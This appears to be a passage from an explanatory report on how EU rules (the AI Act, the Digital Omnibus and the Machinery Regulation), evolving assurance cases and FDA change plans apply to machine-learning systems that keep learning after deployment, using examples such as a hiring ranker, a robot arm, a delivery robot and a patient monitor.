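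Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later receives. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain. Suppose a system ranks job applicants and learns from how well those hired perform. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college near the bottom, employers won't hire them, and the system will never get the data that would correct its mistake. The one-parameter model that stopped acting after two bad results had the same problem.

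To find such a bias, a company may need sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets companies process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct serious biases. For systems that are not high-risk, it specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

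The Omnibus left Articles 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. None of the rules for high-risk systems in the table below applied in December 2026:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
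| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". It isn't obvious whether the changes a learning system makes to its own parameters could count.

Aviation is largely outside these provisions. Under the Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements need only "be taken into account" when the EU writes new aviation rules on AI safety components, so the Act doesn't override EASA's preference for fixed models.

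### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for products such as industrial robots. It replaces an older directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must assess the six categories listed in the European Parliament's summary of the law. Two of these concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

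The category depends on whether the learning part ensures a safety function. Suppose a robot arm learns faster ways to stack boxes, while a separate sensor with fixed software stops the arm when a person comes close. The arm probably wouldn't need an independent assessment on this ground, because the learning part doesn't ensure a safety function. It would need one if the arm learned when to stop for people. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to put safety in a fixed run-time monitor and let only the other software learn.

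Annex III of the regulation requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set limits on the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

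The limit on movement is easy to enforce because a simple monitor can stop an arm that is about to leave a marked area, whatever the arm has learned. But the arm could still injure someone inside that area by moving too fast, so the limit can't replace the other safety requirements. The limit on the task is harder to express as a rule that a monitor can check, especially for a robot that does many jobs.

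The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions installed after the sale must cover five years. The small controller described earlier produces 58 megabytes of data an hour, so a year of continuous operation would take only about half a terabyte. But an investigator who wanted to replay the decisions would also need the parameters in use at the time, and it is unclear whether a change that the machine makes to its own parameters counts as a new software version.

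The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" either. Cristal Standards (2025) calls this a grey area and suggests that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. In ordinary language, a network trained once and then frozen doesn't evolve. If authorities decide that it counts as self-evolving because machine learning produced its behaviour, manufacturers will need an independent assessment for many frozen models too. The rules would then treat frozen networks the same as networks that keep learning, although engineers can test frozen ones much more thoroughly.

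The AI Act's requirements would originally have applied directly to machinery, alongside those of the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus ended this overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the Omnibus's explanation that, given the nature of the sector, "it is appropriate to move to a sectoral approach". The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's. The new requirements may not apply until August 2028. Until they do, the regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour are the main ones for learning machines.

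### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case sets out the argument that a system is safe. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. Engineers traditionally complete it before the system goes into service. For a system that changes, some researchers propose revising the case throughout the system's life.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for part of the case. Engineers would write a contract for each learned component, stating the conditions it assumes and the properties its outputs should have. The paper calls these contracts "evolving, versioned assurance artefacts" that should change with the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from operation.

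Suppose a delivery robot uses a network to detect pedestrians. Its contract might assume that visibility is at least 50 metres, and require the network to detect 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 30 metres. Operating evidence can then change the case in several ways:

- The robot's records show fog on 8 per cent of days, although the engineers had assumed 1 per cent. They have to keep the robot indoors on foggy days or test it in fog and rewrite the contract.
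- The company replaces version 7 of the network with version 8. The test results for version 7 stay on file, but they no longer support the claim about pedestrians unless the engineers can justify carrying them over.
- The robot hits a bollard that the network took for a shadow. The engineers add a claim about bollards, which the original case didn't mention.

Zheng and colleagues also want a component to report when its assumptions no longer hold. In fog, the network should output "unknown" rather than "no pedestrian", so that the rest of the system can slow down.

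This would make it much easier to see which evidence applies to which version. But the proposal is part of a research agenda and has not been through a certification. Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's whole life among the open challenges.

Operating evidence also has gaps. If the network fails to see a pedestrian, the robot's records may contain no pedestrian, so someone has to check the images or compare them with another sensor's data. Rare failures also take a long time to appear, and if the network changes every day, each version contributes at most 24 hours of evidence. It also has to be decided who approves revisions to the case. If the regulator must approve each one, the company has to wait for reviews again, but if nobody outside the company does, the company may revise the case to suit its own needs.

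### Changes nobody foresaw

Advance approval works best when engineers can list the possible changes, measure what matters about each, and test a new version before anyone depends on it. Retraining a monitor to reduce false alarms fits this description because the engineers know what should improve and what must not get worse, and they can wait for the test results before releasing the new version.

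A plan gives much less protection against side effects that its tests don't measure. As in Hamm and Zhang's experiment, the average can improve despite a serious loss in one category. For example, a monitor might detect more emergencies in adults but fewer in children. The FDA asks manufacturers to test high-risk groups separately, which would reveal this problem. But manufacturers can test only the groups they have thought of, and the harm might fall on patients with an unusual combination of illnesses.

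The same difficulty affects the rule that unplanned changes need a new review. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer happened to notice that its monitor had learned to predict instability. If the model had instead learned to rely on a signal that only one brand of sensor produces, the manufacturer might not have noticed, and so would have had no reason to ask for a review.

If a hospital begins to admit much sicker patients, the monitor may perform worse without any update, so the tests for new versions won't detect the decline. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to track how their devices perform in use. It also asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version, where applicable. Going back helps when an update caused the problem, but not when the patients have changed.

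A plan is also unsuitable for a controller that must adapt in flight to unforeseen damage, because there is no time to test new parameters before using them.

For such a controller, the regulator could approve limits instead of a list of changes. The water tank's controller is stable for every θ between 0 and 1.8, so the learning rule may set θ to any value in that range without a new test, even for a reason nobody anticipated. The Machinery Regulation's limit on movement similarly applies whatever the robot has learned. The engineers still have to foresee the conditions in which the limits are safe. If the tank springs a leak, the level can settle below 100 litres even though θ stays in its approved range.
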